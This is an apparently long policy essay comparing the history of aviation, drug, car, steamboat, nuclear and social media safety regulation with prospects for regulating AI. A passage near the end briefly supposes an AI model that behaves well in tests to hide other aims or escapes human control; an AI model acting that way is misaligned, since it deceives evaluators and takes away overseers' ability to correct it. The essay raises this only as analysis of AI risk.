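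The 1,500-hour rule was also a poor match for the cause of the accident. Both of Flight 3407's pilots had well over 1,500 hours, and the captain had more than 3,000. The plane crashed because he reacted wrongly to a stall warning, so better stall training addressed the cause more directly than a minimum number of hours. Strong public demand can get a law passed, but the measure chosen may be one that is easy to explain rather than one that addresses the cause.

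### How much safer, and because of what?

Flying became safer at an astonishing rate. Issues in Science and Technology gives these rough figures for fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown:

| Period | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| End of the 1920s | 100 |
| 1930s | 10 |
| 1950s | 1 |
| 1970s | 0.1 |

The same article's own numbers suggest that flying is at most about 20 times safer than in the 1970s. That is still a very large improvement, but far less than the article's claim of another 1,000 times. Its numbers imply that American airlines fly about 20 million miles a day. At one-thousandth of the 1970s rate, there would be a fatal accident roughly every 140 years, but passengers died in five of the last 15 years.

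Better aircraft may account for part of the tenfold drop in the 1930s that followed the rules of 1926. Downs notes that safer designs were entering production before the Act passed, as the stock of old warplanes ran out. Engines were also getting lighter and more powerful. Later, jets replaced propeller planes, which tended to be riskier, and radar let controllers see aircraft they had previously tracked with maps and telephones.

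The effects of rules and technology are also hard to separate because the government supplied some of the technology. By the middle of 1929, MacCracken's office had lit the transcontinental airway and installed radio beacons that marked a continuous course from Omaha to New York. And a rule can make companies adopt an invention faster than they otherwise would. Engineers had already invented a device that warns pilots of other aircraft when a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. Congress then required every large airliner to carry it.

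Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, ran into this problem in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), her study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She wrote that technology had improved safety substantially over 40 years. But she couldn't readily measure either technology or the strictness of regulation, so her model combined their effects with those of everything else that changed from year to year.

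Small commuter airlines offer something closer to a test. In the late 1970s the FAA tightened their rules on pilot qualifications, crew training and maintenance, and listed the minimum equipment their flights had to carry. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85. Most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, where those rules would be expected to help. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) calls the apparent effect dramatic, but also reports that the risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell by about two-thirds over nearly the same years, from 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 7.4 million. Some of the commuter airlines' improvement may therefore have come from whatever was making all flying safer.

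Rules probably saved many lives, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement in safety they caused. American aviation grew enormously under strict regulation, which counts against the view that such regulation must stifle a young technology.

### The learning loop

Aviation's most valuable safety achievement may be its system for turning one airline's accident into a change at every airline. The system starts with a legal duty to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident, so the airline can't choose whether outsiders learn of it.

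The NTSB has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents since it began work in 1967. It looks for causes, but it does not write aviation rules or run air traffic control. This separation addresses a problem dating from the 1920s, when the office investigating a crash might have contributed to it. American law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in damages suits, much as a 1929 Senate bill had proposed. This lets the public see the findings while giving witnesses less reason to fear a lawsuit.

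The board then makes recommendations, which the FAA can reject. In a 2010 statement from her office, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York complained that the FAA had ignored such recommendations "time and time again." The law passed after the Buffalo crash required the FAA to report to Congress on what it does with them.

If the FAA accepts that an aircraft has a dangerous defect, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This order describes the unsafe condition, sets a deadline, and applies to every operator of that aircraft or part, including those that have never had an accident. Each operator must show that it has fixed the problem in its own fleet.

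The loop also includes close calls, which pilots, controllers and other workers have been able to report confidentially since 1976, without fear of retribution, to a system run by NASA. Investigators need this information more as flying gets safer, because there are fewer crashes to learn from.

The investigation of the Air France Flight 447 crash led to changes across the industry. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing 228 people. Searchers spent two years and an estimated $40 million finding the fuselage. Ice had disrupted the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the pilots had mistakenly held the plane in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, other manufacturers tested their sensors in icy conditions, and airline pilots around the world had to train for stalls at high altitude.

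The loop can also be too slow. In August 2016 a fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines jet, and the plane landed safely. A year later the FAA proposed an order to inspect similar engines. The order still wasn't final in April 2018, when a blade broke on another Southwest jet and a passenger died. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close near that airport, but nobody with the power to change the routes had acted on them.

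Self-driving cars, a form of AI already in public use, have only part of this loop. In October 2023 a robotaxi from the company Cruise ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. Eight months later a Waymo car struck a metal barrier and also kept moving, pushing the barrier into five parked vehicles. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the road safety regulator can order a recall of one defective design, but it can't order every company to test for the same dangerous behavior.

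### Do unsafe airlines lose customers?

If passengers reliably avoided unsafe airlines, airlines would have a strong reason to be careful even without a regulator. Economists have tested whether passengers do this by looking at how an airline's share price and bookings change after a crash.

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) examined 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers aboard, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, worth about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Before 1978, when the government controlled fares and routes, crashes had virtually no effect on demand. After 13 later accidents, airlines lost the equivalent of 10–15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months, but the estimate was so uncertain that the loss might have been due to chance. Borenstein and Zimmerman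 judged the fall in share value small compared with the total social cost of a crash.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) asked whether investors distinguish between careless airlines and unlucky ones. They compared 34 crashes that pilots had caused with 22 in which the airline wasn't at fault. As Rose reports, shares fell about 2.3% over two days after the pilot-error crashes, a loss of up to $31 million. Higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of that loss. *The Flight from Equity*, published in *Regulation*, then an American Enterprise Institute magazine, took an early version of this work as proof that travelers can spot unsafe airlines and will avoid them. Rose was more cautious, because shares fell about half as much after no-fault crashes, and the data couldn't rule out that the two drops were equal.

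The response to two DC-10 crashes makes market pressure for safety look even weaker. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people in what was then the worst domestic accident in American airline history. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days, and a further 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. But a study of 18 routes found no systematic change in passengers' use of the plane from the six months before the crash to the six months after, so investors may have been reacting to the regulator more than to the public. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, a third of customers avoided the model for two weeks, and most had returned within two months.

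Passengers' behavior makes sense given how little they can see of an airline's safety. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, argues that airlines rarely compete on safety because customers wouldn't notice if one were safer than average, and so wouldn't pay extra for it. Rose points out that customers may react mildly to a crash because one accident is little evidence of an airline's general safety, and that they might still punish an airline harshly if it neglected safety. The studies can't show whether the threat of losing customers deters airlines so well that none neglect safety, or hardly deters them at all.

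Rose's own study gives some reason to worry about companies under financial pressure. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7% lower. This held when she compared each airline with itself over time, so the result wasn't simply due to better-managed airlines being both safer and more profitable. The effect seemed strongest for smaller airlines and was unclear for the largest, which the FAA may have watched more closely. A later BYU study of 133 airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse financially than in the recent past. On that account, the risk is greatest when a company is close to its financial target and tempted to save a little more. Both studies found that money affected safety, even in one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country.

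### Boeing's 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. American law lets it delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. The people who designed a system usually understand it best, which is a good reason to delegate, but the 737 MAX showed how the arrangement can fail.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't know how far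 Boeing had expanded the software.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The software repeatedly forced the nose down, and all 189 people aboard died. Within ten days the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such an emergency. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the same failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed another 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

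Much of the process of learning from accidents had worked. Investigators had the wreckage and a strong suspicion about the cause, and the FAA had issued a binding order. But the order relied on pilots to overcome a design fault, and the FAA relied on the manufacturer's judgment of how dangerous that fault was. Flying had become so safe that legislators heard more about the burden of oversight than about the need for it, and a few weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more of its work.

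Congress changed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act gave the FAA a say in which company employees may act on its behalf, set penalties for managers who pressure them, required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS, and protected employees who report problems. Delegation continued because the FAA still needed Boeing's engineers. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and investigators found that four bolts were missing. Nobody died, but the reform had evidently not fixed the problems in Boeing's factories.

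The MCAS case is a strong argument against letting developers certify themselves, even in an industry with an excellent record. It also shows that a regulator can't relieve a developer of its duty, because the people who expanded MCAS knew about the change earlier and more fully than any inspector could have. The EU's AI regulator is in a similar position, since it depends on tests that developers design, and it has far less experience than the FAA had.

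### Could AI learn the same way?

*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses air safety to criticize the AI industry. It cites the American aviation system, which handles over 44,000 flights a day with about one fatal accident a year. It also quotes an investigation of a broken fan blade that counted the flights made by that blade and 15 other cracked ones. It adds that NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing a rocket's crew, who are volunteers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%.

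The gap between those numbers is hard to excuse. But the comparison is less fair in setting a mature public system against young companies. Air traffic controllers work for the government, and the accident report came from the NTSB. When aviation was as young as AI is now, airline employees were destroying wreckage. Public institutions built most of what Yudkowsky and Soares admire, over a century of crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI doesn't have a century, and that people can't learn by trial and error from a machine that kills everyone. But they go too far in saying that no developer is even mildly cautious, since some companies now have safeguards and outside reviews.

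How much of aviation's experience applies to AI depends on what let aviation learn from its accidents. One factor was that early aviation had dozens of fatal crashes a year, and minor failures often had the same causes as deadly ones. A cracked fan blade is the same problem whether or not the plane lands safely. AI also fails constantly in small ways, and developers can learn from that. But the gravest dangers, such as an engineered epidemic or a model that escapes human control, have few or no precedents. A model that behaved well in tests to hide other aims would be dangerous, and its deception would also leave developers with fewer small warnings.

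Plane crashes are also almost impossible to miss. Rose reports that in the year to September 1989, the New York Times ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets, or 138 for every thousand deaths. It ran seven about cancer, or 0.02 per thousand deaths. Some AI accidents, such as those involving robotaxis, are just as visible, but others are easy to miss. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, the only record may be on the developer's servers or the user's own computer, and the public may never learn that AI was involved.

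Investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed. A self-driving car accident is easier to investigate in one respect, because engineers can replay it from the car's cameras and logs without having to search for a flight recorder. With a large language model, engineers can replay the conversation and still not know why the model answered as it did, because developers train these models without specifying their inner workings. When several companies supplied the model, the tools and the materials, as in the pathogen case, it may also be unclear whose product needs fixing.

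The most important difference between aviation and AI is that a plane crash leaves society able to fix the problem. Even the worst crash kills hundreds of people, and regulators can ground a whole fleet within days, as they did with the MAX. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading models in hacking ability. If AI's first disasters are about as large as the Lion Air crash, society may well learn from them as it did in aviation, but it won't get that chance if the first one is vastly larger.

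Finally, the people who die in plane crashes are mostly the airline's customers. This is why manufacturers asked for regulation in 1926, and why safety and sales have tended to go together since. Some AI harms also fall on the customer, such as when a chatbot encourages a user's suicide. But a company that pays for an AI model to write software has little commercial reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Even airline passengers, with their own lives at stake, punished unsafe companies only mildly. People harmed by products they never chose may be angrier, though. Research from the 1960s and 1980s, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, found that people tolerate voluntary risks about 1,000 times as readily as involuntary ones. Since these bystanders aren't customers who can switch to a competitor, their anger can protect them only through courts and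 governments.

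## Drugs, cars, steamboats, nuclear power and social media: when harm led to law

Aviation was unusual because its manufacturers asked for regulation. In most of the cases below, sellers fought regulation. The wait for a national safety law ranged from less than a year to more than sixty years. All five cases are American, so differences between countries don't explain why some laws took longer than others.

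### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats began killing people soon after they reached the western rivers. The boiler of the *Washington* burst on the Ohio in 1816, and later explosions killed thousands. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Philadelphia sent a panel's safety recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama required inspections in 1826. By then, accidents had sunk or destroyed 41% of all steamboats built. Five more states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state, and steamboats crossed state lines.

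*Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a legal history of the explosions, lists several reasons Congress hesitated: opposition from boat owners, disagreement about why boilers burst, and serious doubt about whether the Constitution let the federal government interfere with private property in this way. Some engineers blamed low water in the boiler, while others thought an explosive gas formed inside it, so legislators who wanted to act couldn't be sure what to require.

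In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. That July, Congress passed its first safety law for a private industry. Under this law, federal judges appointed inspectors for each port (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). The inspectors had to be skilled and could have no financial interest in making boilers. But they were to inspect a boat "when called upon for that purpose" and give the certificate to its owner or master, so the law depended on the cooperation of the owners and masters it was supposed to restrain.

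Steamboats continued to explode. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. The new law set up nine supervising inspectors with a proper organization under them and required licenses for pilots and engineers.

In 1966 the historian John Burke told this story as one of an unregulated industry that failed and a government that learned to control it. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi tested that account in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, using new data on explosions, deaths and traffic. They found that the Act of 1852 cut explosions dramatically at first, but the Act of 1838 had no such effect. Boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, so the 1852 law sped up an existing improvement. Langlois and colleagues think the government may have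 done more good by funding boiler research and spreading the results. In the 1830s the Treasury had paid for experiments at Philadelphia's Franklin Institute to find out why boilers burst. A government can evidently make a technology safer before it has the votes or the legal authority to regulate it.

### Drugs and the bills already waiting

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put together an exhibit of legal products that were harmful or useless, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors." A bill to replace the Act reached Congress in 1933 and stayed there for five years. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but Congress still hadn't passed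 the bill.

That autumn the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a raspberry-flavored liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* puts the deaths at 105, and USP, which sets quality standards for American medicines, at 107. Many were children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had labeled them "elixir," which implied that they contained alcohol. The company's owner expressed regret but denied responsibility, since nobody had made a mistake in manufacturing it.

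President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths came to light. By the FDA's account, the outcry pushed the bill through Congress and also changed it to require companies to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. The disaster had exposed the lack of this requirement, and legislators had a nearly finished bill to add it to.

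A drug disaster also led to a law in 1962, though the connection was looser. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had started hearings on the cost of medicines in 1959. His main concerns, according to the FDA, were high prices and the length of patents. Meanwhile, a German company was selling thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Only an estimated 17 were born in the United States, because an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey found the safety studies incomplete and refused to approve the drug. Even so, the company seeking approval had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients received them.

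Kefauver's bill was losing momentum in July 1962 when he alerted the press to what Kelsey had prevented. President Kennedy signed the amendments that October. The best-known provision required companies to prove that a drug works, although thalidomide did work as a sedative and the FDA had already kept it off the market under the 1938 law. Other provisions, such as the duty to get patients' consent in drug trials, were more relevant to the thalidomide case. Kefauver's proposals on patents and prices, the original purpose of the hearings, were dropped.

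The 1962 law had large benefits and drawbacks. The FDA reviewed roughly 3,400 drugs already on sale and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Peltzman's critics reasonably replied that drug discovery was slowing in other countries too. Still, nobody has a good count of the people who died waiting for a drug, and they don't appear in newspaper photographs as thalidomide's victims did.

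### Cars

In 1899, an electric taxi in New York struck Henry Bliss, the first American known to have died in a car accident. Federal safety standards for cars came 67 years later. The National Safety Council estimated that car accidents killed 49,000 people in 1965.

Safer car designs existed before legislators required them. In a 1959 magazine article cited in the Federal Highway Administration's history of the period, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, stressed that people already knew how to make vehicles safer. Ford had sold a car with many safety features in 1956. Manufacturers preferred to blame drivers, and in most crashes a driver had done something wrong. That made it easy to overlook whether cars could be designed to keep the steering column from piercing the driver's chest in a crash.

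In November 1965, Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car manufacturers of choosing style and profit over safety. *Auto safety crusader Ralph Nader testifies before Congress* describes how General Motors had investigators spy on him from early February 1966 and search his private life for something to discredit him. The spying brought the book a lot of publicity. The company's president apologized before a Senate subcommittee, the book became a bestseller, and the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law in September 1966, ten months after the book was published.

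The delay in regulating car safety ended because of a scandal over a company persecuting its critic, not because of any single crash. Tens of thousands of deaths a year had become ordinary. It's hard to see how anyone could have forecast from the number of deaths that such a scandal would lead to regulation.

Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell 75%, from 5.30 in 1965 to 1.33 in 2022, according to federal statistics. It is unclear how much of this fall the Act caused, because the rate had already fallen by a slightly larger percentage in less time, from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, without any federal standards. It had then stopped falling, so the Act may well have restarted the improvement. The government's road safety agency later estimated that seat belts, air bags and other vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Some of those technologies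 were on sale before any rule required them, so the total doesn't measure the effect of the law alone.

### Nuclear power

The federal government strictly controlled nuclear power before any civilian disaster. The technology grew out of weapons research, and nobody could run a commercial reactor without a government license. An accident at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators in 1961. In 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation from an agency that had also promoted nuclear power, much as the Commerce Department had once both promoted and regulated flying.

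On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues that operators might cut back the emergency water in this situation, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

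More than 100,000 people left the area. The roughly two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than that of a chest X-ray, and most later studies found no clear increase in deaths. Even so, the commission stopped licensing new plants for about a year, then imposed new requirements for control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. The operators created their own safety body within months. President Carter's investigating commission, which blamed human failures more than equipment, also warned that a company absorbed in complying with a huge rulebook can mistake compliance for safety.

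People still disagree about whether the rules did more good than harm. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly tightening regulation had quadrupled the price of a nuclear plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to meet a new requirement. Utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal, which kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for each unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. If Cohen is right, rules written to calm a frightened public may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

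The timing doesn't fit that story very well. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that American reactor costs were climbing steeply in the decade before the accident. Utilities had started canceling orders in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand grew more slowly than they expected. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering services and on-site supervision. Regulation can cause some of those expenses, but so can poor management.

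The benefit is even harder to estimate. The accident hurt almost nobody, but it destroyed a new reactor and left a cleanup bill of about a billion dollars, so its owner would have gained from better rules. The larger benefit is a lower chance of an accident like Chernobyl, but severe accidents are too rare to measure that chance directly. Some of the requirements surely cost more than they were worth, but nobody knows whether the whole set did, because that depends on how much they reduced the chance of a severe accident.

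### Social media

In 2006 Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself after receiving cruel messages from a fake MySpace account that an adult neighbor helped run. By August 2026, the United States had a few federal laws on particular problems, including children's data and intimate images posted without consent, but Congress was still considering the main bills on how platforms treat young users.

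Support for such laws is old, and it is very broad for laws about children. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of American adults favored requiring parents' consent before a minor could open a social media account. Support for more regulation of technology companies in general is weaker, at 51% in Pew's 2018 survey, 56% in 2021 and 44% in 2022. In August 2026, lawyers choosing a jury for a trial of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, couldn't find one prospective juror who would call those platforms safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*.

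Congress has come close to passing a children's online safety law several times. In 2024 the Senate passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out the "duty of care," a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against particular harms to minors. Senators consider that provision essential, and several called the House package "toothless." In August a Senate committee unanimously approved a different version. Hagen (2026) notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the two chambers would then have to reconcile their versions.

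Besides industry lobbyists, the opposition includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Writing for the group in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, McKinney (2026) objects that the House package would control people's web browsing and private messages. Rules about boilers and brakes raised no such problem because they didn't affect anyone's speech. But Britain, the European Union and Australia have all passed broad online safety laws, so the nature of the harm can't fully explain the American delay.

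American courts have moved faster than Congress. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million. The judge let the verdict stand. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. Meta and Snap settled a second case there in the autumn, during jury selection.

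The states have won much larger sums. After The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook knew Instagram could harm teenagers, attorneys general from both parties investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. Meta settled in August 2026, about a week into the trial. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours, better age checks, and limits on features such as "like" counts. These terms resemble those of a safety law, but they bind only Meta.

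New Mexico stayed out of that deal. In October a judge there ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy. The case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that harvested Facebook data for political advertising in the 2016 election. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the jury had found more than 43 million violations, which makes the penalty about $580 per violation. Meta expects to win on appeal, and its shares rose 2% after the announcement. If the judgment stands, it will cost the company about an eighth of one year's revenue, a decade after the conduct.

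It's too early to know whether the settlement will make teenagers healthier. Researchers still disagree about how much social media contributed to the decline in teenagers' mental health.

### Why some responses were quick

The table gives two delays for each case, one from the first known harm and one from the event that finally produced action.

| Case | First known harm | Trigger | Who wanted rules, and who resisted | Delay from first harm | Delay from trigger | Measured effect |
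|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Boiler explosion, 1816 | *Moselle* explosion, 1838 | River states and cities; boat owners | 22 years | 3 months | None found |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Same | Seven explosions in eight months | Same | 36 years | Under a year | Sharp early drop in explosions, on top of steady improvement |
| Drugs, 1938 | Dangerous legal products, on record by 1933 | Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | FDA and reformers; parts of the industry | 5 years | 8 months | Safety evidence before sale; lives saved unknown |
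| Drugs, 1962 | Thalidomide births, late 1950s | Press reports, July 1962 | Kefauver; drug companies | About 5 years | 3 months | Over 1,000 ineffective drugs identified; fewer new drugs |
| Cars, 1966 | Death of Henry Bliss, 1899 | Nader's book and the spying scandal | Nader and some senators; manufacturers | 67 years | 10 months | Death rate down 75% by 2022, after a similar earlier fall |
| Nuclear power, 1979–80 | Idaho reactor deaths, 1961 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Regulator and worried public; utilities, over cost | Licensing came first | Under 2 years for new rules | Cost and benefit disputed |
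| Social media | Death of Megan Meier, 2006 | Press reports, 2021 | Parents and states; platforms and some civil liberties groups | 20 years, with no broad federal law by August 2026 | 5 years to the states' settlement | Not yet known |

Congress usually acted within a year of a triggering event, but most of the delay came before that event. Governments therefore seem to respond quickly when the delay is measured from the trigger, but hardly at all when it is measured from the first death.

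Harm seems to lead to law sooner when it is sudden and people agree on its cause. A hundred deaths from one medicine in one autumn had more effect on Congress than 49,000 road deaths in a year, because the road deaths came a few at a time and every year was much like the last. Steamboat explosions were also sudden, but their cause was disputed, and they went on for 22 years before the first federal law and another 14 before an effective one. The problem with the medicine was clear, whereas engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded, car manufacturers could blame drivers, and scientists are still arguing about how phones affect teenagers.

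It also matters who the victims are and whether the public can picture them. Poisoned children and babies with missing limbs made the drug laws very hard to oppose. Most people who died in cars were strangers to the public, but General Motors created a living, recognizable victim by harassing Ralph Nader. The lawsuits against Meta have had a similar effect by presenting the cases of individual teenagers to juries.

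Having a bill already drafted shortens the last stage more than anything else. The 1938 Act's drafters had spent five years working out their disagreements, so Congress could add the missing safety test and vote. But a ready bill may not have been written for the problem at hand. In 1962, the thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass a bill that Kefauver had designed for other purposes. Matthew Barnett's advice to concentrate on making AI regulation well targeted is therefore sound, but the drafting has to happen before the public is frightened, because afterwards legislators will pass whatever is ready.

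Organized opponents slowed nearly all of these laws. They lost most quickly when they had embarrassed themselves or when the guilty company was small. Massengill, for example, had far less political influence than the car industry. Meta is far larger than either was, and it can afford billions of dollars in payments while the argument continues.

Seven rows can't show how much each of these factors matters, since they tend to occur together. A sudden poisoning, for example, usually has a clear cause and identifiable victims. The rows do show that a company's own conduct is often all that protects people for years. Massengill could legally have tested its solvent on animals in 1937, and car makers could legally have fitted the safety equipment Moynihan wrote about in 1959. An AI developer that waits for regulation before taking a known danger seriously is in the same position, and it can't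 tell whether the delay will last eight months or sixty years.

### The cases nobody remembers

These cases are famous largely because most of them ended in a law, so they are a poor guide to how often harm leads to one. Suppose 100 technologies cause serious disasters and 25 of them end up with strong safety laws. A historian who studies only those 25 laws will find a disaster behind each and may conclude that disasters produce regulation, even though it followed in only a quarter of cases. The other 75 technologies would be missing from the history books because they led to no law to write about and no agency to keep a record of them.

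Table saws may belong to that forgotten group. They cause about 4,000 amputations a year in the United States. The harm is sudden, the victims are identifiable, and the cause is undisputed. Around 2000 an inventor demonstrated a saw that stops within milliseconds of touching skin, and in 2003 he asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to make such protection mandatory. Twenty years later the commission was still considering a rule, even though nearly everything that seemed to speed up the drug laws was present, including a specific proposal. Other manufacturers opposed the rule, partly because the inventor held the patents.

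The selection can also mislead in the other direction, because some dangers are removed without a law. Some companies fix a danger before anyone calls for legislation, and some products disappear because customers abandon them, as passengers abandoned hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. A fair estimate of how often harm leads to law would have to start from a list of dangerous technologies drawn up before their outcomes were known. Of the examples here, social media comes closest to meeting that standard, since people worried about it long before they knew how it would end, and it is also the one on which Congress has done the least.

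## How public opinion becomes law, and what stops it

For years, most Americans have wanted stricter rules on children's use of social media, yet Congress has struggled to agree on any. Part of the reason is that people can tell a pollster they support a law without doing anything to get it passed. Politicians have more reason to worry about salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act, than about support alone.

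Suppose 70,000 voters in a district favor strict AI rules and 30,000 oppose them. If the issue would decide the vote of 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents, a legislator who backs the rules gains 700 votes and loses 1,500. Voting against the rules is then safer, even though 70% of the district wants them.

Governments often follow public opinion when it moves far enough. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved together, especially after large and lasting shifts in opinion on salient issues. Opinion also seemed to affect policy more than policy affected opinion, though Page and Shapiro warned against concluding that American government is responsive on every issue. If AI follows the same pattern, a month of alarm after an incident will matter less than a shift in opinion that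 lasts for years.

### Why demand fades after a law passes

How much regulation people demand depends partly on how much they think they already have. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which turns on the heat only while the room is colder than the setting. He wrote this as R = P\* − P, where P\* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is their demand for more, or for less if R is negative.

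The table uses invented numbers to show how public demand for stricter AI rules would change under two possible laws. On a strictness scale from 0 to 100, the public wants rules that score 70 and current rules score 20, so demand starts at 50.

| Situation | Strictness people want (P\*) | Strictness they think they have (P) | Demand for more (R) | Real strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any law | 70 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
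| After a strong law | 70 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| After a weak law with a lot of publicity | 70 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| After a disaster exposes the weak law | 80 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Both laws cut demand from 50 to 10, although the strong one adds 40 points of real strictness and the weak one adds 10. People can easily learn that a law has passed, but few can tell whether the tests it requires would detect a dangerous model. A weak law may therefore relieve the pressure that could have produced a better one, and the pressure may not return until someone gets hurt.

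Wlezien's evidence partly supports this worry, although it concerns government spending, not regulation. Wlezien used annual surveys that asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various things, and measured demand for more spending by subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little". Each extra 1% of growth in the defense budget lowered that figure by about 2.7 points, after allowing for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. The same growth in combined spending on five social programs lowered it by only about 0.18 points. Wlezien found no reliable response on crime, foreign aid and space, which mattered less to voters.

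People also reacted to the budgets Congress approved, not to the money agencies later spent. If regulation works the same way, passing an AI law will calm the public well before anyone knows whether the regulator enforces it.

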